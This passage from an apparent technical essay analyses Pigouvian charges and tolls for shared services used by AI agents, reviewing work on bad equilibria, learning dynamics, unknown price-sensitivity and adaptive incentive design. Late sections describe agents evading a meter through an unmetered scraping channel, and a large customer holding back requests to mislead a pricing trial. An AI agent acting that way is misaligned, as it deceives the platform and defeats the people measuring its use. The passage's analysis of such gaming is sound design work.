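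Now suppose marginal harm is 0.9 for the first tenth of users and 0.1 after that, and abstaining costs each agent 0.5. Social cost is 0.5 if nobody uses the resource and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if everybody does. Both outcomes are equilibria under the Pigouvian charge. The charge is 0.9 when nobody uses the resource, so no agent gains by starting, and 0.1 when everybody does, so no agent gains by stopping. The price of anarchy is 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8.

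The charge is correct at the bad equilibrium, because a lone user would do 0.9 of harm for a gain of 0.5. Society benefits overall only once more than a fifth of the population has joined, and no single agent can bring that about. A constant charge of 0.3 avoids the problem. It is below the gain of 0.5 at every level of use, so everybody joins.

### How much a bad equilibrium can cost

Let H be the highest marginal harm divided by the lowest, which is 9 in this example. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy under the Pigouvian charge can be as high as H, so the loss is unbounded if H is unbounded. A constant charge at the geometric mean of the two extremes, here √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, limits the loss to at most a factor of √H.

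No other charge has a better guarantee, even one that varies with use. Suppose marginal harm is 1 for a tiny group of first users and 1/H for everyone else. The designer must choose a charge for very light use without knowing α. If that charge is at least 1/√H, every agent's cost of abstaining might equal it. The agents are then indifferent, so use can stay tiny at a social cost of at least about 1/√H, when full use would cost only about 1/H. If the charge is below 1/√H, perhaps only the tiny group needs the resource, and each member's cost of abstaining equals the charge. They use it, and the harm is over √H times their benefit.

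The guarantee covers only the worst case, and in other cases a constant charge can do worse than a Pigouvian one. The table keeps the marginal harms of 0.9 and 0.1 and varies what agents lose by abstaining. Social cost is in brackets.

| Cost of abstaining | Social optimum | Equilibria under the Pigouvian charge | Equilibrium under a constant 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | everyone uses it (0.18) | nobody (0.5) or everyone (0.18) | everyone (0.18) |
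| 0.29 for everyone | everyone uses it (0.18) | nobody (0.29) or everyone (0.18) | nobody (0.29) |
| 0.15 for everyone | nobody uses it (0.15) | nobody (0.15) or everyone (0.18) | nobody (0.15) |
| 0.31 for a tenth, 0 for the rest | nobody uses it (0.031) | nobody (0.031) | that tenth (0.09) |

At 0.29, the constant charge removes the good equilibrium and keeps the bad one. In the last row, the constant charge loses a factor of 2.9, close to its limit of 3, while the Pigouvian charge is exactly right.

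All of this assumes that the designer knows the harm but not the agents' needs. Babaioff and colleagues note that the problem becomes trivial once the designer knows both. For instance, if abstaining costs everyone 0.5, a flat charge of 0.1 is enough. Small dips in marginal harm also matter fairly little. If marginal harm never falls below some rising curve and never exceeds it by more than a factor of γ, charging according to the curve loses at most a factor of γ. So if marginal harm never drops more than 10% below its earlier peak, the loss is at most about 11%.

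In a queue, unlike in this model, agents who stay away escape the delay. Babaioff and colleagues also analyse that variant and find that no toll can limit the loss for every possible delay curve. In their counterexample, the delay is flat, jumps within a very narrow range of use, and is then flat again. The last few users to arrive gain almost nothing and slow down everyone already there.

### Which equilibrium learning agents reach

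When agents respond only to current conditions, the equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. Babaioff and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents under a Pigouvian charge, picking one at random each round and switching it to its best reply. Marginal harm was 1 until 12% of the agents used the resource and lower after that. Runs that began with 5% or 10% of agents using it settled at 6%, while a run that began at 50% ended with everyone using it, which was the optimum. Runs that began at 11.5% and 12.5% also split between these two equilibria.

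The outcome therefore depends on the service's history. If everyone already used the service when it was free, the new charge starts low and they keep using it. If the charge is in place from launch, the first agents face the highest price and may never start using the service.

Random mistakes can help a population reach the efficient state. In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, Sandholm (2005) studies a finite number of agents who are charged for the harm they currently do and revise their choices one at a time. They follow the logit rule, choosing an option with payoff π with probability proportional to exp(π/η), where η is the amount of noise, so they usually pick the best option and occasionally a worse one. Sandholm proves that when η is small, the population spends nearly all its time at the efficient state in the long run, wherever it started. As in the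 mean field game, the full charge makes total payoff the potential, and logit agents spend most of their time where the potential is highest.

The long run may be very long, though. In the example where abstaining costs 0.5, suppose nobody uses the resource at first and η is 0.1. Joining is 0.4 worse than abstaining, so each agent joins by mistake about 1.8% of the time. With 20 agents, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to lower the charge for the next user to about 0.1, and at least two agents make this mistake about 5% of the time. With 1,000 agents, 100 must make it together, and the probability of that at any given moment is below one in 10⁴⁰. This kind of noise can therefore rescue small populations, but it is unlikely to rescue the large ones that mean field theory describes.

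*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) shows that when total harm is convex, meaning that marginal harm never falls, a charge on current harm leads the population to efficient behaviour from any starting point, even if agents never make mistakes. The result holds for a wide class of learning rules. Roughly, agents must move on average towards options with higher payoffs, and the population must keep changing as long as any agent could gain by switching. Sandholm checks the convexity condition in models of road traffic, computer networks and pollution.

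It matters that these learning rules are gradual. Suppose every agent in the request-rate example responds at once to yesterday's average *m*, expecting the same delay and charge as yesterday. Each chooses 1 − 2*m*, or zero if that is negative. From 0.3, average use goes to 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, then alternates between 1 and 0. Without the charge, it would alternate only between 0.3 and 0.7. Because the charge follows current load, agents overreact to it as well as to the delay. If a random half of the agents reconsider each day, average use converges to the optimal 1/3, as it does with any share below two-thirds.

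Agents can also linger at a saddle point, a state from which social cost rises in some directions and falls in others. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, gives an example with two identical roads, on each of which travel time equals the traffic. Half the drivers value an hour at 1/2 and half at 3/2. At the optimum, one road carries 5/12 of the traffic, all of it drivers who value time highly, and everyone else takes the other, slower road. There are two optima because either road can be the fast one. If both kinds of driver split evenly between the roads, the charge for current harm is the same on both and nobody has a reason to move.

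From some starting points, the learning process Fujishima studies leads to this even split, so the designer cannot be sure of reaching an optimum. I would not make much of this case on its own, because the even split costs 0.5 against 0.479 at the optimum, and a small disturbance in almost any direction sends the drivers towards one optimum or the other. I find Fujishima's remedy more interesting. The designer observes only total traffic and sets each toll as if the mix of drivers on that road were already the optimal one. These tolls are wrong until the drivers reach the optimum, but they favour one of the two optima, and Fujishima proves that the drivers reach it from any state in which both kinds use both roads.

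A related approach in mean field theory adds common noise (random shocks that hit every agent at once) and then shrinks it to zero. Cecchin and Delarue (2020), in *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games*, prove that only equilibria that minimise the potential remain in the limit. In a fully charged game of this type, those equilibria would therefore be social optima. But Cecchin and Delarue had to design the noise specially, with an extra cost term and a force that keeps every state occupied. *Remarks on potential mean field games* (2024) points out that different kinds of vanishing noise can select different equilibria. In a game studied by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, vanishing noise does not select the equilibria with the lowest cost to a typical player. That game has no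 charge, so it is not a counterexample for charged games, but it shows that vanishing noise does not always favour good outcomes.

### Raising the charge gradually

A designer can set the starting point by phasing in the charge. At correction strength λ, the first users in the example pay 0.9λ. If abstaining costs 0.5, "nobody uses it" is an equilibrium only when λ is at least 0.56. The designer can set λ to 0.5, wait for everyone to join, and then raise it to 1. By then the full charge is only 0.1, so everyone stays.

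The same procedure fails when abstaining costs 0.15. Everyone again joins at a low λ and stays as it rises to 1, but the optimum is now for nobody to use the resource. Starting low favours heavy use even when that isn't best. The designer would have to raise λ above 1.5 until the agents leave, then return it to 1, where a charge of 0.9 keeps them away. Carmona and colleagues proved that behaviour changes continuously with λ under conditions that leave only one equilibrium, so their result doesn't apply here.

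*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proves that a temporary intervention can have a permanent effect in a different kind of game. Agents choose between a wasteful technology and an efficient one, and each technology pays more the more agents use it. The population starts locked into the wasteful one. The agents follow Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which they mostly choose what has paid well and sometimes explore. The designer taxes all earnings at the same rate, which makes the agents care less about the difference between the options and explore more. In one example, the wasteful technology's share falls smoothly to 69% as the tax rises, then drops to 15% when the tax passes a critical level. The designer can then remove the tax, and the population moves to the efficient technology and stays there. This tax is not a Pigouvian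 charge, since it doesn't make either technology cheaper relative to the other. The result's only lesson for λ is that the order in which a designer applies different values of λ can decide the outcome.

### When there are only a few agents

With finitely many agents, bad equilibria can appear even when delay rises steadily with use. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* calculates the worst price of anarchy over all games of a given type. The Pigouvian toll charges each agent for the marginal harm it causes.

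| Delay rises at most | No toll | Marginal-harm toll | Best constant toll | Best toll that varies with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearly | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| with the square of use | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 |

The designer sets the tolls in the last two columns for each road separately, without knowing the rest of the network. One equilibrium is still optimal under the marginal-harm toll, and the figure of 3.00 comes from the worst of the others. The worst cases also involve networks that grow with the number of agents. On a fixed network, the marginal-harm toll becomes optimal again as the population grows.

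Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, ask how strongly agents prefer to stay in such bad equilibria. They define the stability margin S as the sum of the increases in cost that each agent would face if it alone switched to its part in the optimum, divided by social cost at the equilibrium. They prove that in any game that reaches the worst-case price of anarchy exactly, S is zero and every agent is indifferent between staying and switching. Their numerical bounds also fall as S rises, so an equilibrium that agents strongly prefer to keep cannot be very inefficient. They conclude that the worst equilibria are probably rare, and that agents may avoid them by choosing at random between options with equal costs. This is reassuring about the figure of 3.00, but less so about games that come close to the worst case, where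 agents may slightly prefer to stay.

The theorem also assumes that delay rises at a steady or increasing rate, and the result is very different when marginal harm falls. In the example where nobody uses the resource and abstaining costs 0.5, an agent that switched alone would incur a cost of 0.9, so the margin S is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. For games with linear delays and no toll, an earlier formula that Hill and colleagues improve on limits the price of anarchy to (5/3)/(2/3 + S), or 1.14 at that margin. Here it is 2.8, so bad equilibria that come from falling marginal harm can be both costly and stable.

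### Queues and flooded channels

We can only infer which of these cases AI agents will meet. Many of the resources they share behave like queues, such as the servers behind an online service, the machines that test new code, or a database. In the simplest queueing model, with capacity 1 and load *x*, the average delay is 1/(1 − *x*) and the marginal harm to others is *x*/(1 − *x*)², which is 2 at half load and 90 at nine-tenths. Marginal harm always rises with load, so a Pigouvian charge should leave a single equilibrium, provided that there are many agents and they don't all adjust at once.

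The exception is a service that has already failed. One more request to a server that is rejecting everything does almost no harm, so a charge that tracks current harm would fall to nearly zero during an outage and encourage many retries. A designer would do better to hold the charge at its level from just before the failure.

Harm probably saturates in channels that depend on human attention, such as a comment section, a job application portal, or the inbox of a volunteer who maintains free software. The first machine-written messages waste readers' time and make them suspicious of the rest. Once readers stop looking, another thousand messages do little further harm. As in the example where abstaining costs 0.15, each agent gains a little by posting, but everyone would be better off if none did, and the Pigouvian charge in a flooded channel is too low to make anyone stop. A flat fee per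 message, set well above the current marginal harm, could clear the channel.

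## Can the charge be found when agents' preferences are unknown?

A designer who can measure how much one more request slows everyone else may still not know what requests are worth to agents, or how strongly agents react to a price. In the request-rate example, the designer can calculate the charge without knowing what requests are worth, because it is *m* per request, where *m* is average use, and a service can count its own requests. The designer needs agents' preferences only to fix a price in advance, because the right price is the harm one more request does at the optimum, and preferences determine where the optimum lies.

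### What a wrong price costs

Suppose the designer posts a fixed charge τ per request. Each agent then does best at *a* = 1 − *m* − τ, so use settles at (1 − τ)/2. Leaving out the charge, each agent's net gain falls short of the optimum by

(3/8)·(τ − 1/3)².

| Posted charge | Use | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.17 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 99% |
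| 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0% |

The share of the improvement lost is the square of the charge's relative error, so a charge that is 10% wrong loses only 1%. A posted charge at twice the right level is no better than none, and a higher one does harm. Doubling the correction strength λ was much less damaging, because a charge of 2*m* falls as agents cut back and settles at 0.5 instead of staying at 0.67.

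Fixed prices are riskier where delay rises steeply. On the road whose travel time grows with the tenth power of traffic, the right toll is worth 0.91 hours. A fixed toll of 1 hour, only 10% too high, makes the other road the better choice even when the tolled road is almost empty. All the drivers therefore leave it, and the average trip takes an hour, as it would with no toll. A toll that varies with traffic is much safer, losing about 2% of the possible improvement if it is set at twice the marginal harm and about 3% if it is set at half. Real services also slow down sharply near capacity, so a designer who is unsure of agents' preferences has good reason to tie the charge to current load, provided that marginal harm rises with use and the agents don't all adjust at once.

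### Agents that care more or less about the charge

The harm in these examples is delay, but agents pay in money. An agent's price-sensitivity β is the weight it gives to one unit of the charge relative to one unit of delay, so it treats a charge of τ as βτ units of delay. An agent with β = 1/2 behaves as if the designer had charged for half the harm. An AI agent might have a low β because its owner hardly notices the bill, or because its instructions give cost little weight.

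Brown and Marden, in *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations*, work out the best toll for a designer who knows only that β lies between β_L and β_U and that all drivers share the same value. Delay on each road rises in a straight line. The designer multiplies every road's Pigouvian toll by a constant μ, and the constant with the best worst case is

μ = 1/√(β_L·β_U),

one divided by the geometric mean of the two bounds.

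Pigou's two roads show why the geometric mean is the right one. With a toll of μ*x* on the second road, its cost to a driver is (1 + βμ)·*x*, and a fraction 1/(1 + βμ) of drivers take it. The toll is right when βμ = 1. If βμ is 3, a quarter of the drivers take the second road, and if it is 1/3, three-quarters do. The average trip takes 0.81 hours in both cases. Charging three times too much therefore lengthens the average trip as much as charging three times too little, so the designer should aim for the middle of the range in terms of ratios.

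If the designer knows β only to within a factor of ten, this rule keeps the price of anarchy to at most 1.09, compared with 4/3 without tolls. (Brown and Marden print 1.083, but their formula gives 1.090.) The designer does not need to know the network's layout or the total traffic. Even a toll that is far too high is better than none. The proof assumes that every route carries traffic before tolls are imposed and continues to do so as traffic grows, which is not true of some networks.

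These results also assume that the total amount of traffic is fixed. In the request-rate example, agents can make fewer requests, and a charge of μ*m* becomes worse than no charge once βμ exceeds 4. With a tenfold range for β, the geometric-mean rule could lose 70% of the possible improvement, because very sensitive agents would cut back too far. A charge about a fifth lower gives the smallest worst-case loss here, 44%.

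Another kind of toll avoids the need to know β at all. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, charge drivers κ times the sum of a road's travel time and its marginal harm. This sum is what the planner wants each driver to take into account. If κ is large, the toll outweighs the delay itself in every driver's decision, and drivers rank the roads as the planner would. A driver with sensitivity β behaves as if paying a fraction

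κβ/(1 + κβ)

of the Pigouvian toll, so raising κ brings everyone's correction strength close to 1. This works for any network with convex, non-decreasing delays, and drivers may differ in their sensitivity. Brown and Marden call these tolls "universal".

The tolls can be very large, however. On Pigou's roads, with β between 1 and 10, setting κ to 10 brings the price of anarchy below 1.001, but every driver then pays the equivalent of at least ten hours for a trip that takes an hour or less. Brown and Marden also derive the best capped tolls for parallel roads with linear delay. With the same range of β, a toll of *x* on the second road and 0.29 on the first keeps the price of anarchy to about 1.03.

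Universal tolls also fail if agents can stay away, a case Brown and Marden leave to later work. In the request-rate example, a charge of ten times each request's total delay cost would cut use from 1/2 to 1/22 when β is 1, leaving agents worse off than with no charge. To prevent this, the designer would have to subsidise each request's value by the same multiple, which again requires knowing agents' preferences.

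A platform might do better to estimate β. It could add a delay of *d* per request for one small random group of agents, add a charge of τ for another, and compare how much each group cuts its use. The delay lowers an agent's use by *d* and the charge lowers it by βτ, so the platform can calculate β from the ratio of the two reductions.

### Learning the charge from observed use

The designer can find the Pigouvian charge without knowing what a request is worth. The charge is load multiplied by the slope of the delay curve, and a service can estimate that slope by measuring delay at two nearby loads, which is easier than writing down a formula for delay at every load. In the request-rate example, a charge of 0.30 leads to use of 0.35, and a charge of 0.32 leads to use of 0.34. Delay per request falls from 0.35 to 0.34, so the slope is 1 and the harm at the first charge is 0.35. This is above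 0.30, so the designer should charge more. Setting each new charge equal to the harm just measured gives 0.35, 0.325, 0.3375 and so on, which converges to 1/3.

*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure for many services at once. The designer knows which services each group of agents can use and how large the groups are, but not how delay depends on load. After each new tax, the agents settle at a Nash equilibrium, and the designer observes the load and delay on every service.

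The designer starts with a tax on each service that rises linearly with its load. If the designer doesn't yet know the slope of delay at the observed load, they change the tax slightly, observe the new load and delay, calculate the slope, and add the result as a new point on that service's tax schedule. A small change in tax could cause a large jump in load, so the designer always adds a gentle upward slope to the tax, which makes the equilibrium unique and keeps it from jumping. A small change could also have no effect, for instance if every agent strictly prefers its current service. The designer then adjusts taxes until some agents are indifferent between services, so that a slight further change moves them. The search ends when no permitted tax change could reveal anything useful.

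Cui and colleagues prove that the final tax brings social cost to within *e* of the optimum after at most 12·*F*²·*B*/*e* rounds, where *F* is the number of services and *B* limits how sharply the delay curves can bend. With ten services, *B* = 1 and *e* = 0.05 (on a scale where the longest delay is 1), the bound is 24,000 rounds, each with up to two different taxes. If agents took an hour to settle after each tax, the search could last more than five years. That is a worst case, but it shows how demanding it is to assume that agents reach equilibrium after every tax. They leave the case of agents that are still learning for future work. They also assume that marginal harm never falls as load rises, which rules out the bad equilibria of the previous section.

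In this model, a minute's delay harms every agent equally. If some agents suffer more from delay than others, the harm depends on who is waiting as well as how many. To set the tolls that Fujishima proposes for this case, described in the previous section, the designer needs to observe only total traffic, but must already know the groups of drivers, their sizes and how much each values time. At the optimum in the two-road example, drivers on one road value an hour at 0.64 on average, and drivers on the other value it at 1.5. The designer multiplies these averages by the observed traffic to set the tolls.

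With these tolls, the designer uses knowledge of preferences to make up for not seeing who is on which road, so they are of little help when preferences are unknown. Fujishima suggests estimating commuters' value of time from their wages, but AI agents have no wages.

### Probing for preferences

A planner can also try to learn preferences directly, by varying prices and watching how agents respond. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a fixed group of agents, each with a private cost that depends on everyone's actions. The planner charges each agent its own price per unit of action. If an agent chooses an action strictly inside its permitted range, its marginal cost plus the price must equal zero. Each such response therefore gives the planner one equation about that agent's marginal cost.

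The planner assumes that marginal costs are polynomials and estimates their coefficients by least squares. If the planner always sets prices to reach the same target, agents respond in nearly the same way each time, and the planner learns little. So the planner posts random prices whenever the accumulated information falls below a rising threshold. Otherwise, it posts the prices implied by its current estimates. The number of random rounds grows roughly as √*t*·log *t* after *t* rounds, so their share of all rounds shrinks over time.

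Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimates falls at least as fast as 1/√*t*, and that the sum of squared excess social costs grows no faster than √*t*·log *t*. Because squaring shrinks small excesses, this guarantees only that the average excess falls at about the rate *t*^(−1/4). If random disturbances affect how agents respond, ordinary least squares gives biased estimates, and the planner has to post each random price three times to correct the bias.

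In simulations with three agents, the errors fell at the predicted rates. When Vasileiou and colleagues fitted cubic polynomials to trigonometric costs, the prices never fully converged to the right ones. A low-order polynomial also fits delay near capacity poorly, so a busy service could have a similar lasting error. The method also scales poorly, because with quadratic marginal costs the number of coefficients to estimate per agent rises from 10 with three agents to about 500,000 with 1,000. Mean field models avoid this growth.

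An agent's behaviour reveals only part of what it cares about. Vasileiou and colleagues leave out any part of an agent's cost that its own action cannot change, because that part does not affect its choices. In the request-rate example this omits nothing important, since an agent that makes no requests suffers no delay. But in the previous section's model, where even agents that abstain suffer the harm, watching their choices would not reveal it. The designer would have to measure that harm separately, which may not be possible.

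The planner is also given the social cost in advance, as a known function of actions and payments rather than the sum of the agents' private costs. In the request-rate example, this would be like telling the planner that average use should be 1/3. The planner could then find the right price by raising it until use fell to 1/3. A platform may well have a target of this kind, such as keeping its servers below a certain load, but that target need not be the social optimum.

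*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents whose actions have lasting effects, as pollution does. In each season, the agents influence a shared state over several steps. The planner knows how the state evolves and what the social target is, but not the agents' quadratic costs. Before each season, the planner announces payments that depend on the state and on each agent's action. The agents play the resulting Nash equilibrium, and the planner then sees a noisy record of the states and actions.

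The planner uses the current estimates to set payments and adds random variations that shrink from season to season. The estimation method corrects for noise in the record, but the planner must know how large that noise is. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average excess social cost tends to zero. They prove the same for the average net payment, so in the long run the scheme neither costs nor raises money on average.

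How fast this happens depends on *n*, the number of variables that describe the shared state. With the best choice of random variation, the bound on average excess cost after *H* seasons shrinks roughly as *H*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)). Halving the bound takes 8 times as many seasons if *n* is 1 and about 2,000 times as many if *n* is 5. Actual performance may be better than the bound, but a planner would still want to describe the shared state with as few variables as possible.

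### Steering agents that are still learning

Inferring an agent's preferences from its equilibrium behaviour requires waiting for an equilibrium. Widmer, Huang and He (2025) remove that requirement in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*. They study a very large population that repeatedly plays the same multi-step game. They assume that the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that each agent's average result over time becomes as good as that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A mediator offers payments to guide the population towards behaviour that maximises a given utility function. After each round, the mediator sees the population's distribution over states and actions, the path of one randomly chosen agent, and noisy readings of that agent's rewards.

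Widmer and colleagues measure success by the steering gap and the steering cost. The steering gap is the total utility the mediator loses over *T* rounds because the population behaves suboptimally. The steering cost is the total the mediator pays out per agent. If both totals grow more slowly than *T* (sublinearly), the average gap and average cost per round tend to zero.

For example, suppose agents have no preference between heavy and light use of a service, and half of them are heavy users, but the mediator wants only a third to be. For each option, the mediator pays the target share minus the current share, plus a constant that keeps payments from being negative. This comes to 0 for heavy use and 1/3 for light use. The average agent earns 1/6, while one that chose heavy use a third of the time would earn 2/9. The difference, 1/18, equals the squared distance between the current shares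 and the target shares.

So in every round, the agents pass up an amount equal to the population's squared distance from the target. No-regret learners can't pass up much in total, so the squared distances and the steering gap must both add up slowly. The payments shrink as the population approaches the target and vanish at the target, so the steering cost also grows slowly. For agents that learn by a standard gradient method, the bounds on both totals grow at about *T*^(3/4). The bound on the average per round therefore falls as *T*^(−1/4), and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

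If the mediator doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another, it doesn't know which distributions the population can reach. It then keeps a set of models that fit the observed paths, picks the most favourable one, and steers agents towards the behaviour that would be best if that model were true. Either the population does as well as the model predicts, or the new observations help rule out the model. The mediator chooses a new target only when the number of observations of some action in some state has doubled, so changes of target become rare.

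Because of these changes, Widmer and colleagues need agents with no *adaptive* regret, which do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy over every stretch of consecutive rounds. An agent with low regret only over the whole period could respond badly to one target and make up the loss under another. The standard gradient method meets the stronger condition, so the requirement is reasonable for software that learns continually.

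Their other main assumption is harder to meet. It allows the crowd to affect an agent's reward, but not how the agent moves from one state to the next. For example, delay can make a request less valuable, but it must not change the agent's next state. In a real overload, requests fail and agents retry them, so the crowd does affect the next state. Widmer and colleagues leave this case to future work.

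The mediator's cost also vanishes only when agents have no rewards of their own. If they have preferences, the mediator must keep offsetting them. Suppose heavy use is worth 0.3 to an agent and light use 0.1. Widmer and colleagues' baseline is a "sandboxing reward" that tops up every option to the same value. Here, that means paying light users 0.2 in every round, or about 0.13 per agent if two-thirds are light users. The proof shows only that payments *above* this baseline become negligible on average, and Widmer and colleagues accept that cheaper schemes may exist. A Pigouvian charge, by contrast, raises revenue while keeping agents at the optimum. A platform that could charge as well as pay could subtract the same amount from every option without affecting choices, as long as no agent left.

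The mediator's utility function plays the same role as the planner's target above. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, instead includes the agent's reward in social welfare, but considers only one principal and one learning agent. The agent's actions affect both of their rewards and the state of a shared environment. The principal first searches for the smallest payment that would persuade the agent to take each action in each state. It offers a fixed payment over a batch of episodes, then raises it if the agent rarely took the action and lowers it if the agent usually did. Halving the range of possible payments ten times locates the smallest payment to within a thousandth of the starting range.

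The smallest payment that gets the agent to take an action measures how much the agent gives up by taking it. If a detour costs the agent 0.2 and saves the principal 0.5, paying the agent 0.2 to take it benefits the principal and raises welfare by 0.3. In the second phase, the principal subtracts these payments from its own rewards and uses a no-regret learning algorithm to find which actions are worth paying for. Helou proves that average welfare approaches the optimum if the agent's total regret grows slowly enough and exploration visits every state often enough.

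Helou's simulation, which is more limited than the theorem, gave an agent a choice between a fast, polluting action, a slower one, and a detour that reduced pollution. Without payments, the agent mostly took the fast action. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised welfare and lowered pollution, but Helou set the subsidy to match the agent's known cost, so the simulation did not test the search for unknown payments. In a large population, the payment one agent needs could also depend on what all the others do.

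### Which requirements a platform could meet

| Method | Designer must know | Designer observes | What agents must do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled tolls (Brown and Marden) | Delay formulas; range of price-sensitivity | Traffic on each road | Share one sensitivity and reach equilibrium | At most 9% above the optimum for a tenfold range, with linear delay and fixed traffic |
| Universal tolls (Brown and Marden) | Delay formulas | Traffic on each road | Reach equilibrium without staying away | As close to the optimum as desired, if tolls can be very high |
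| Learned tax (Cui and colleagues) | Who can use which service; how sharply delay can bend | Load and delay on each service | Reach equilibrium after every tax | Near-optimal tax after a limited number of rounds |
| Tolls from total traffic (Fujishima) | Preferences and group sizes | Total traffic on each road | Adjust gradually | Optimum for two groups on two roads |
| Probing with prices (Vasileiou and colleagues) | Social target; general form of costs | Each agent's action | Reach a unique equilibrium every round | Average excess cost tends to zero |
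| Probing over time (Zhang and colleagues) | Social target; how the state evolves; noise level | Noisy record of states and actions | Reach equilibrium every season | Average excess cost and net payment tend to zero |
| Steering (Widmer and colleagues) | Utility function; class of possible rewards | Population distribution; one agent's path and rewards | Have no adaptive regret | Average gap tends to zero, as do payments above a baseline |
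| Transfers (Helou) | Its own rewards | The agent's states and choices | Learn with low regret | Average welfare tends to the optimum, for one agent |

A platform that hosts AI agents can easily observe load, delay and the number of requests from each account, which covers what the designer observes in the road-toll methods, the learned tax and the first probing method. The platform can also change prices often and offer different prices to different accounts.

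Agents' rewards are much harder to find out. A developer that trained its agents by reinforcement learning may have their reward function. But a platform that hosts other people's language model agents sees only what they do, and the agents may have no explicit reward to report. Such a platform cannot use the full version of steering by Widmer and colleagues. An agent whose model stays fixed between tasks may also fail the no-regret condition, unless it keeps a record of past charges and acts on it.

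It is also difficult to check whether agents have reached equilibrium. Software might react to a new price within seconds, while its owner reviews the budget once a month. A platform that measures the response too early would underestimate β and then charge too much. The platform also needs agents to respond to the current price rather than try to influence future prices. An agent with a negligible share of total use has no reason to try, but a large customer could hold back requests during a trial to convince the platform that a low price is enough.

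The easiest method to put into practice is the one from the request-rate example. The platform varies the price slightly, measures how load and delay change, and sets the charge to load multiplied by the slope of delay. It repeats this slowly enough for agents to adjust. If delay costs all agents about the same, the platform doesn't need to learn what their requests are worth, but it still needs at least a rough estimate of β to express the harm in money.

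## What if the harm cannot be fully written down?

Adjusting a price in this way corrects errors in its size, but only for the use that the platform counts. Some harm usually goes uncounted because nobody can measure it, people disagree about whether it is a harm, or nobody has thought of it yet. A small error in the charge for counted use does little damage. But if agents can do the same harm in a way the platform does not count, even a charge set at exactly the right level can leave everyone worse off than no charge.

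### A channel without a meter

Suppose agents can also reach the shared service through a second channel that the platform does not meter. For example, they might load ordinary web pages and extract the data instead of calling the service's official interface. Each request through this channel costs the agent 0.1 more in real resources, such as computing time, and slows the service as much as any other request.

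Without a charge, nobody uses the second channel, and each agent nets 0.125. Now the platform charges 1/3 per metered request, the correct Pigouvian charge. Every agent switches, because 0.1 is less than 1/3. An agent then does best at *a* = 1 − *m* − 0.1, so use settles at 0.45, and each agent's net gain is

0.45 − 0.45²/2 − 0.45·0.45 − 0.1·0.45 = 0.101.

Use has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.45, and each agent wastes 0.045 on the more expensive channel. Unlike revenue from a charge, this money does not go to anyone who could return it. The meter reads zero, so the platform could mistake this outcome for complete success.

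While the unmetered channel stays open, the best charge is just under 0.1. Use is again 0.45, but agents stay on the metered channel and waste nothing, so each nets 0.146. This achieves about half the possible improvement. The table shows how the result depends on the extra cost of the unmetered channel.

| Extra cost of the unmetered channel | Net gain with a charge of 1/3 | Net gain with the best charge |
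|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.166 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

In the first three rows, the best charge is just below the extra cost. Among escape routes cheaper than the charge, the most expensive wastes the most. Once an escape route costs more than 1/3, nobody uses it and the full charge works.

A charge equal to metered use would do a little better than a fixed charge of 1/3, because it falls as agents move their use off the metered channel. It settles at 0.1, with each agent using 0.1 on the metered channel and 0.35 on the other. Each agent nets 0.111, which is still less than with no charge.

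### Why rewarding measured work can backfire

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied the same problem in employment. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher who wants higher pay spends less time on creative thinking. In 1989, one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, even gave pupils answers to questions on the state's tests.

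In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks, and effort on one task can make effort on another more costly. Leaving aside the employee's dislike of risk, the best payment for a unit of measured work is its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The same reasoning gives the best charge on a metered channel:

harm per metered request − (share of discouraged requests that move elsewhere) × (harm per request made elsewhere).

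Suppose a request does 1/3 of a unit of harm in either channel, and 60% of the requests that the charge discourages on the metered channel move to the other one. The best charge is 1/3 − 0.6 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13. If requests do twice as much harm in the other channel, the best charge is about −0.07, so the platform should pay agents 0.07 per request to stay on the metered channel. In the example above, no requests move while the charge is below 0.1, and all of them move once it is higher.

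Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that it can be best to offer no incentive. A homeowner wants a building contractor to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to be courteous and careful, which is hard to measure. If the job is worthless without courtesy and care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will do some work without an incentive and will divide it as the employer asks. An AI agent that already follows a general instruction to limit its use of shared services might be in a similar position. A precise price on one kind of use could then lead it to abandon its general restraint and consider only that price.

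Their other remedy is to restrict the alternatives. An employer who can't measure a salesperson's work well may forbid them from selling other companies' products. "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives," they write. For the platform, this means blocking the unmetered channel. A charge of 1/3 then gives agents 0.167 each again.

### Why the list of harms stays incomplete

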